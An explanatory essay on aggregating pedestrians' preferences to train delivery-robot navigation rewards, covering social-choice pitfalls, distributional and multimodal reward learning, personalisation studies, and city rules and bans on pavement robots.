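Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. This may be roughly true of raters who misjudge every distance by a similar amount. The condition is far from met in the invented pavement example, where the standard deviation of individual utilities is 3.3 for the fast pass, 0.12 for the medium one and 0.06 for the slow one.

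### Rivals, copies and false answers

An option's Borda count also depends on which other options raters see. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average utility and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other options. But B has a higher Borda count, 1.3 against A's 1.2, because it wins 90% of its comparisons with C.

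If nobody had been shown C, A would have won. A robot's options are the movements in its recordings, so including clips of clumsy movements could change which of two good paths it prefers.

Recordings of a robot also contain many near-copies, since a policy can repeat almost the same pass thousands of times. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies can change the fitted rewards even though it adds no information about what people want. A possible correction gives less weight to options in crowded regions, but it requires a definition of when two paths are similar. A definition based on the gap between robot and person might count overtaking a man from behind and meeting him head-on as similar, though he would probably find them different.

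Raters can exploit the rule as well. Suppose some of the raters who like A best, making up 15% of all raters, falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's count falls from 1.3 to 1.15, and A wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but a delivery company's staff might, and so might residents who want the robots gone.

A different failure comes from the reward model's limited form. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward made of weighted features can rank one option above another even when every rater prefers the other. The same weights apply to every comparison, so fitting the rest may cause the model to get the unanimous one wrong. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

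### Learning a spread of rewards

One remedy is to stop forcing each option into a single number. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each option a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

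where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads the probability over a fixed set of reward levels. With three levels, this distribution fits the error-free answers from the pavement exactly:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Medium pass | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Slow pass | 90% | 0% | 10% |

If we draw a level for each pass, let the higher one win and split ties evenly, we get 90% for all three pairs. Engineers can then make the robot cautious by having it judge each pass by the bottom 1% of its range. It would choose the medium pass, the only one whose level is never low.

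But the model has detected the disagreement and not how much each side stands to lose, so it rates the worst outcomes of the fast and slow passes as equally bad. In reality, the worst outcome of the fast pass is −10, for a wheelchair user, while that of the slow pass is 0.8, for a walker.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on reward models for chatbots. Half of the training comparisons favoured the more helpful response and half the less harmful one, and the model did not know which criterion applied. The researchers then used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers:

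| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from caution, since without it both new models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. The test also suited the method, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that a model could not guess the criterion from the prompt. This is good evidence that software can find and use a sharp disagreement, but disagreements among pedestrians may be less clear.

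Caution can also lead a robot to choose a path that everyone finds mediocre over one that nearly everyone likes, regardless of why the others object. For example, if a handful of people hate robots that stop, a very cautious robot might not stop for anyone.

### Learning several rewards

Another approach is to learn a separate reward function for each kind of preference. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, give the example of a robot putting away a banana. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf for cooked meals has some room and the toy shelf has plenty. People disagree about where the banana should go, and a robot that learns a single reward function from all of them is likely to fail.

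The model assumes that each answer comes from one of *M* reward functions, with unknown probabilities. The software estimates the functions and the probabilities together, without a record of who gave which answer. It also picks the questions that should give the most information about both.

Pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to distinguish disagreement from error. The 90% figures from the pavement could come from 90 walkers and 10 wheelchair users with opposite preferences, or from 100 people with the same preferences who answer each question wrongly one time in ten. Rankings can separate these cases. The two groups would produce only two orders, fast–medium–slow and its reverse, whereas people who make mistakes would also produce others, such as medium–fast–slow.

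Myers and colleagues therefore have people rank *K* options at a time. They show that unlimited rankings are enough to identify the reward functions, except in rare special cases, if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means factorial. Six options are enough for two groups, and eight for up to six groups. Someone ranking eight of FAPL's 15-second segments would have to watch two minutes of video and remember all of it.

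They tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and a real robot arm, with data from several people, and report that it needed less data than the methods they adapted for comparison. The method assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, so someone again has to list the features that matter.

It may be easier to keep track of which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal the mix of preferences, but one is not. In the pavement example, suppose each person compares fast with medium and then medium with slow. If there are two groups, 10% of people give the minority answer both times, but if everyone has the same preferences and makes independent mistakes, only 1% do. FAPL's raters gave far more than two answers each, so a team like theirs could run this check without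 asking more questions.

Myers and colleagues chose not to sort answers by person, partly because people are inconsistent. A usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. A wheelchair user might likewise want much more room on a slope than on level ground.

A single reward function can also have several peaks, which is different from having several reward functions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out that one person may prefer both aggressive and timid driving to a style in between, which could cause an accident. Similarly, two friends on a pavement may be happy for a robot to pass on either side of them. A robot that averaged those two paths would drive between the friends.

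A robot with one reward for people who walk and another for wheelchair users can apply whichever fits the person ahead, but it has to recognise that person's needs through a camera. A wheelchair is visible, but poor balance or a fear of robots often isn't. Some people will also object to a machine classifying them by disability. When a person walking and a wheelchair user are both nearby, the robot needs a rule for choosing between the two rewards.

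### Protecting the worst-off group

One such rule is to choose the path whose worst-affected group does best. In the invented pavement example, that path is the slow, wide pass. Under this rule, a small gain for 90 people cannot justify a disaster for ten.

Supporters of average utility can reply that the rule ignores how many people are affected. Moving from the medium pass to the slow one lowers utility by 0.1 for each of 90 walkers, a total of 9, and raises it by 0.5 for each of ten wheelchair users, a total of 5. If 9,000 walkers lost 0.1 each, the rule would still choose the slow pass. But average utility lets the people with the most extreme utilities dominate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

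Halpern and colleagues mention one compromise between these positions, Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If one option gives two people 2 each and another gives them 3 and 1, the sums are equal but the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the more even option. Multiplication makes little sense with negative utilities, so a value of −10 would first need a new zero point.

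The zero point is also a problem for the worst-off rule. Comparisons can't determine whether a constant has been added to all of a group's values, so engineers could add 0.5 to the wheelchair users' three values, making them −9.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The worst-off group then gets 0.9 from the medium pass and 0.8 from the slow one, so the rule switches to the medium pass. This change would not affect the ranking by average utility.

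Engineers can avoid this by comparing losses. A group's loss from a pass is how far that pass scores below the group's favourite. Walkers lose 0, 0.1 and 0.2 from the three passes, and wheelchair users lose 11, 0.5 and 0. The slow pass has the smallest worst-case loss, wherever the zero point is set.

But if the wheelchair users answered inconsistently because the videos were hard to judge, and their fitted values shrank to a third, their loss from the medium pass would fall from 0.5 to 0.17. The medium pass would then have the smallest maximum loss. A group that gave a tenth of FAPL's 1,500 answers would also have only 150 to train its own reward model on, so the estimates would be least reliable for the people the rule is meant to protect.

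### One robot, several principals

All these methods collect answers first and train the robot afterwards. An assistance game treats learning and acting as one problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) sets out the basic version, in which a human and a robot take turns acting towards the human's objective. Only the human knows the objective. The robot starts with a belief about it and updates this belief whenever the human acts. Because the human knows what the robot believes, the human can choose an action partly to teach the robot about the objective.

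*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that acts for several people, its principals, whose interests may differ widely. When teaching the robot, each person may want to mislead it about how strong their preferences are, and results from voting theory suggest that this can't be ruled out in general.

Fickinger and colleagues analyse a game in which people first choose among several options themselves, which shows the robot what each of them likes. The robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Anyone who wants to mislead the robot has to pick an option they don't like and accept the result. The researchers examine how far this discourages dishonesty.

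A rater loses nothing by answering a comparison query falsely. On the pavement, a walker gains only 0.1 if the robot passes fast instead of at medium speed, so a walker would not give up more than that to deceive it. A wheelchair user would gain 10.5 from the opposite change, so they could give up much more to signal their preference and still benefit. Actions that require people to give something up can therefore convey some of the information that comparisons lack about how strongly people hold their preferences.

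Exaggerating a preference is harder for some people than for others, though. If the robot learned from the detours people made, a walker could exaggerate by taking a few extra steps, while a wheelchair user might have to go back to the last dropped kerb. Passers-by also don't know that they are playing a game, and many never notice the robot. The researchers chose to make the robot maximise the sum of payoffs, but another team could choose to protect the worst-off person instead.

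### Adapting a robot to one person

A robot that serves a single person does not have to combine different people's preferences, and personalisation has produced some of the best results with real users. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations*, De Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022) had 24 people wear a headset and draw paths for a robot on a virtual floor. They drew three to five paths for each of eight standing positions, four in a corridor and four in a room, which took about 20 minutes. They could set the robot's speed along each path with a trigger.

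The team trained a separate policy for each person in each setting. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have found the shortest path and barely avoided the person, so they penalised departures from the demonstrated movements. They also gave the reward for reaching the goal only in the demonstrations, which steered the robot towards situations like those the person had drawn.

The policies reflected individual preferences. One participant wanted the robot to curve smoothly around them within view, and another wanted it to follow the wall. On average, people kept the robot at least 1.1 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Compared with two standard planners, they rated their own policy as more comfortable, less likely to come unpleasantly close, and better matched to their preferences.

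However, everyone saw the personalised policy last, which may have affected the ratings, and nobody tried a policy trained on another participant's paths. The study is good evidence that policies trained on people's drawings beat standard planners, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from matching the individual. The researchers recorded the demonstrations themselves for a follow-up, *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022), in which the person could walk while the robot moved.

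Comparisons can personalise a robot too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, started with a robot arm that could already feed someone. For each situation, the arm's original policy proposes ten movements in order of likelihood. A second network then alters them slightly, leaving the original policy unchanged. Training keeps the altered movements close to the originals while making their order match the person's reward model.

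They first tested this in simulation with three types of user (neutral, cautious and impatient) and three tasks (feeding, giving a drink and scratching an itch). The simulated users answered 5,000 queries for each combination. The new method reduced the arm's success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points. Retraining the original policy directly on the user's preferences reduced it by 11 to 22 points. A method that learned mostly from preferences was 43 to 53 points below the original policy, although it had used 50,000 queries in its original study.

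Eight people then tried the real arm. Each compared 10 pairs of movements in person and 190 on video, and later rated the results. They were more satisfied with the new method than with the original policy or direct retraining. Direct retraining made the arm feel more personal but did not make people more satisfied, apparently because the arm sometimes stopped the spoon too far from the mouth. The test was small, with only three trials per method for each person, but it suggests that users won't accept worse feeding in exchange for a more personal style.

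A navigation robot could face the same trade-off if adapting to one person's preferences made it worse at avoiding everyone else. It would also have to learn those preferences with less effort from people, because few passers-by will spend 20 minutes drawing paths or answer 200 questions for a robot they meet for five seconds. The 2026 system that turned written remarks into rules and weights would require less effort.

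Some personalisation methods for chatbots need only a handful of answers from each user. According to Halpern and colleagues, these methods describe each person as a mixture of a few shared reward functions and estimate only the proportions. A robot could presumably do this for its owner or a regular customer, but not for a stranger who has given it no answers.

### One path past several people

A robot can drive only one path at a time, and that path affects everyone nearby, whereas a chatbot can give two users different answers to the same question. De Heuvel's participants wanted 1.1 m between themselves and the robot on average. Giving that much room to a person on each side would require at least 2.2 m between the two people, which is impossible on a two-metre pavement. The robot also can't satisfy both a man behind it who wants it to hurry and a wheelchair user in front who wants it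 to slow down.

Switching between the groups' rewards would not settle the disagreement fairly. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn several rewards and pick one at random each time, which keeps a chatbot's answers varied. If the delivery robot picked in proportion to each group's numbers on the invented pavement, it would follow the walkers' reward on nine trips out of ten, and each wheelchair user would face the fast, close pass on those trips.

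A delivery robot can avoid some conflicts between people's preferences by waiting until only one person is near. The customer's parcel then arrives later, and anyone behind the robot has to walk around it.

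## What path comparisons leave out: permits, limits and bans

Every method for combining preferences, like every comparison query, starts with a robot already on the pavement. A query offers only path A and path B, so the rater can't answer that the street should have no robots, fewer robots, or a lower speed limit for all of them.

Suppose a street without a robot scores 0, and two residents value the robot's paths as follows:

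| | Path A | Path B | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing no robot over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 3 | 2 | 73% | 5% |
| Second resident | −3 | −4 | 73% | 95% |

Both residents prefer path A to path B equally often, so their answers train the same reward model. But one welcomes the robot and the other wants it gone, and no number of comparisons between the two paths would reveal that difference.

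Researchers could add a "no robot" option. CHOP's annotators could already answer that both paths were bad, and the new option would let the software fit a score for an empty pavement too. But raters would still be judging one robot on one trip, and some people object to the number of robots. Josh Robertson, who started a petition against delivery robots in Chicago, at first found them "kind of neat", according to the news site MyJoyOnline, which calls him John Roberts. He changed his mind after his family had to dodge one, and he began to wonder what a walk would be like among dozens. In September 2026 at least a dozen robots from one company, Coco, blocked a pavement in the city, as CBS News reported in *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Raters who saw each robot's path separately might have approved them all.

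Other objections apply whichever path the robot takes, so comparing paths doesn't capture them. Two lawsuits in Chicago accuse Coco and its rival Serve of illegally collecting people's facial and hand data through the robots' cameras, which both companies deny. A British union that represents couriers fears the robots will take its members' jobs.

### What cities decided

Toronto banned delivery robots that people controlled remotely. Tiny Mile, a local company, began using them there in September 2020, with staff in an office steering them at up to 6 km/h (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). In 2021 Ontario proposed a pilot scheme for such machines. The city's accessibility committee responded by unanimously recommending a ban, and its chair called the pilot "yet another dangerous hazard" for people with low mobility or low vision, children and older residents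 (City of Toronto, 2021, *Automated Micro-Utility Device Oversight and Regulations*).

In December 2021 Toronto's council banned the robots from pavements and cycle lanes until a provincial pilot was in place, and told staff to consult manufacturers, disabled people and the police. Staff later postponed their report to 2023, according to the City of Toronto's *Referral of Item DI21.1* (2022). MyJoyOnline still listed the prohibition in 2026. A human driver can recognise a wheelchair and wait for it, which is roughly what a good reward model is meant to do. But the committee objected to another obstacle on the pavement, so better driving would probably not have changed its recommendation.

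San Francisco acted earlier, voting in December 2017 to ban robots from most pavements and restrict them elsewhere, as Wessling (2021) reports in *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots*. According to MyJoyOnline, the city limited them to its less busy parts.

Chicago's City Council approved a pilot programme in 2022. Coco received its licence in November 2024, and Serve followed with 50 robots in September 2025. The city had about 100 robots when the GRASP Lab posted *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Robertson is petitioning the city to halt the programme until it has evaluated the robots' effects and set rules. The petition had more than 4,600 signatures by the time of the privacy lawsuits, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy*. The pilot expires in May 2027 unless the council ends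 it sooner or extends it.

When Coco and Serve wanted to expand in Chicago's 1st Ward, Alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed residents about it online. He received roughly 500 responses, according to Futurism, which cited Block Club Chicago. La Spata (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* that 83.7% strongly disagreed with further expansion. He refused the expansion but let Coco stay in the small area it already served.

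The respondents chose themselves, and people who dislike the robots had more reason to answer. If 30% of residents strongly disagreed and they were 12 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey would produce the same figure:

$$\frac{0.30 \times 12}{0.30 \times 12 + 0.70 \times 1} = 83.7\%$$

Strong opponents would be a minority of residents only if they were more than five times as likely to respond as everyone else. That is possible, so the survey can't establish what share of the ward's residents object. But about 400 people objected strongly enough to answer. The question was about expansion, so the answers don't show how many people wanted Coco to leave the streets it already used.

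Self-selection can favour the robots too. A petition called *Stop Toronto City Hall from Banning Innovation* collected over 2,000 signatures, and its organiser contrasted them with about 50 people who had emailed in favour of the ban. Surveying people on the street also reaches those with no strong opinion, although anyone in a hurry can still refuse. For *Robots Among Us*, students in San José asked 82 pedestrians who had shared the pavement with robots about their first reaction, sense of safety and interest in deliveries. Even if the 82 were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

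### The operators' case

Serve's director of government affairs told Block Club that robot delivery "is an option for the consumer" and "not a mandate". A customer can pick another form of delivery, but a pedestrian can avoid the robot only by walking somewhere else.

The operators' environmental argument, that robots reduce traffic and emissions, applies to more people. The Chicago Sun-Times (2026) quotes a speaker who says that a burrito not delivered by robot will arrive "in a car or a truck or something else". Whether a robot reduces traffic or emissions depends on what it replaces. A courier on a bicycle produces almost no emissions, and some customers would have walked.

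Serve says its robots carry 1/3,000th of the kinetic energy of a car, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*. This is a good argument for replacing cars, which can kill people at crossings, but a weaker one for using robots on the pavement, where people previously met neither cars nor robots. Starship, which has operated in Britain since 2018, calls its robots friendly, polite and careful. But a five-day study on an Arizona campus in 2021 recorded 40 dangerous near-misses with pedestrians, most of them the robots' fault, according to a commentary in Policy Options. That is eight a day, though we can't tell how risky each encounter was without knowing how many there were.

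Santa Monica has 50 to 100 Coco robots, and the manager of its programme told Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, that complaints were infrequent. A Chicago alderman whose ward had served as a testing ground said residents' questions were infrequent too. These reports suggest that not everyone hates the robots. However, people who step around a robot and walk on leave no record, and those who want to complain have to know where. Chicago's city hotline had no category for robot complaints until December 2025, a year after Coco's first robots arrived.

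The robots can also help people who never order from them. Coco passes the locations of obstructions, such as badly parked scooters, to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind and partially sighted people. The service is live in four American cities, including Chicago. Coco also identified three places in Venice, Los Angeles, where missing dropped kerbs made whole blocks inaccessible to wheelchairs and robots, and the city added them. Tu found no other case of a city using such data to improve access. A reward model trained on path comparisons can't weigh these benefits against the inconvenience of the robots, because the benefits are the same whichever path a robot takes.

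### Rules that fix a trade-off in advance

A speed limit settles part of the exchange between pedestrians' comfort and delivery time before any training starts. Engineers can build it into training as a constraint:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to } v_t \le v_{\max} \text{ at every step}$$

Here *r̂* is the learned reward and *v* is the robot's speed. If the penalty for speeding were 0.1 per step and reaching the goal sooner gained 0.2, the robot would speed. A constraint rules out speeding however large the gain. For a robot like the one from Lausanne, which picks from a list of 80 movements, engineers can delete the ones that are too fast.

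A proposed ordinance in Miami-Dade County, Florida, would limit delivery robots to 8 mph on pavements and 6 mph in busy areas, according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026). Robots would have to yield to pedestrians and could stand idle for at most 30 minutes. Operators could face fines of up to $500. Commissioners scheduled the final vote for 17 November 2026. The higher limit is more than twice a normal walking pace, so a robot could still come up quickly behind the man on the pavement.

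Weight matters as well as speed, because together they determine kinetic energy, ½*mv*². The figures for Pennsylvania below come from Han and colleagues, and the two for existing robots and crash tests from Policy Options. The energies follow from the weights and speeds:

| | Weight | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Starship or Kiwibot robot, at most | 45 kg | 7 km/h | 85 J |
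| Crash tests that found a risk of severe injury | 60 kg | 11 km/h | 280 J |
| Ontario's proposed limits, 2021 | 125 kg | 10 km/h | 480 J |
| Pennsylvania's limits | 227 kg, unloaded | 19 km/h | 3,260 J |

Both sets of legal limits allow more energy than the crash tests involved, and Pennsylvania's allows over 11 times as much. Injury also depends on the robot's shape and where it hits someone, so the table is only a rough guide. But it shows that a fixed, public limit can still permit serious harm.

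Pennsylvania also defines delivery robots as pedestrians, which Han and colleagues say ostensibly gives them the same legal rights as human residents. Under a 2020 law, the state's transport department regulates them. The Philadelphia Inquirer explains in *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* (2026) that cities can't add licensing requirements but can restrict the robots where they are a safety hazard. After robots arrived in central Philadelphia in March 2026, a state representative asked the city to use that exception on narrow and crowded pavements.

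Philadelphia councillors have also proposed charges on robot deliveries. One proposed a surcharge of $1,000 per delivery, which would amount to a ban. In October another proposed a tax of 5% or 50 cents per delivery, whichever is greater, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026). He wanted to protect jobs and city revenue, but a tax could also reduce the number of robots without changing how any of them drives. In September 2026 the council of Glendale, California, set the number directly by approving a one-year pilot with two operators and 30 robots each, which the city can cancel at 30 days' notice, according to Butcher, in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*.

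A duty to yield is much harder to turn into a constraint. Ontario's proposal included one, but the chair of Toronto's accessibility committee noted that it came with "no details on how". Stopping might count as yielding, but on the two-metre pavement a stopped robot of Ontario's maximum width, 74 cm, would leave only 126 cm for everyone else. An international standard could define the duty more precisely. In 2021, Tiny Mile pointed the council to ISO 4448, a standard for robots in public areas that was then in development.

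### Fixed rules compared with learned rewards

A pedestrian can know a speed limit without knowing anything about the robot's software, and the limit stays the same until someone changes the law. A learned policy can change whenever its developer retrains it, and people on the street find out when they encounter the robot. However, fixed rules make only the extremes of the robot's behaviour predictable, so a pedestrian who knows the speed limit still doesn't know which side the robot will pass on.

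In principle, learned rewards fit situations better than fixed rules do. The 8 mph limit is the same whether the pavement is empty or the robot is about to overtake someone from behind, which people found less comfortable than meeting it head-on. A reward model can learn to favour slowing down before overtaking if its input shows which way people are facing. Fixed rules also have loopholes. Depending on how Miami-Dade defines idling, a robot might comply by moving forward a metre every 29 minutes.

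The fixed rule is clearly better for accountability. If a robot breaks the speed limit, an inspector can check its log and fine the operator. If it passes the man at 25 cm because a neural network scored that above waiting, it may not have broken any rule, and he would have to work out whether to blame the raters, the developer or the operator. An investigator could run the reward model on the recording to see how much higher the close pass scored than waiting, but could not tell from the score why. Human monitors can also step in when Chicago's robots get into difficulty, so the investigator would first have to establish who or what was driving.

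### Limits on the reward, or data for it?

In training, public decisions could either limit the learned reward, as a speed limit does, or serve as more data for it. If they served as data, software might lower the score of any movement that led to a complaint and treat votes and surveys as further comparisons.

The best argument for bounds is that training turns every piece of data into a reward that other rewards can outweigh. Suppose engineers entered the 1st Ward's survey as a comparison that "no expansion" won 83.7% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would give it a lead of ln(0.837/0.163) = 1.64. If 99 in 100 raters choose a path without a collision, that path's lead is 4.6, so the residents' refusal would count for just over a third as much as avoiding a collision. A large enough gain in deliveries would then outweigh the refusal, but it could not override a limit on where robots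 may go. The limit also holds when the reward model is wrong, and Tien and colleagues found that even very accurate models can be.

Supporters of using public decisions as data can reply that rule-makers often know less about encounters with robots than the training software could learn. Tiny Mile's chief executive complained that Toronto's decision "didn't include any research", and the company argued that a ban limits the city's ability to study the robots. Rules also go out of date. Toronto's council voted for its ban in December 2021 and staff did not plan to report back until 2023, while developers can retrain a policy on last month's complaints. A dataset could also, in principle, include people who would never attend a council meeting and whose views a vote may therefore miss.

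That last advantage depends on someone collecting such data, and the raters so far have been a narrower group than the people who answered La Spata's survey. Bounds can be unrepresentative too, since in Pennsylvania the state sets most of them for pavements its legislators may never use. The two uses of public decisions suit different questions. Path comparisons don't cover whether robots may use a street, how many or how fast, so collecting more answers can't settle those questions. Councillors can hardly write a rule for how a robot should pass the man within those limits, and complaints would be useful data there.

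The City of Boston plans to test a small number of robots in a couple of neighbourhoods and learn how residents feel before deciding whether to expand. A trial like this could collect both kinds of answer if the city can still refuse at the end. Glendale kept that power by making its agreements cancellable. In Philadelphia, even if residents told the city that they didn't want the robots, the city might still have to show that the robots were a hazard before restricting them.
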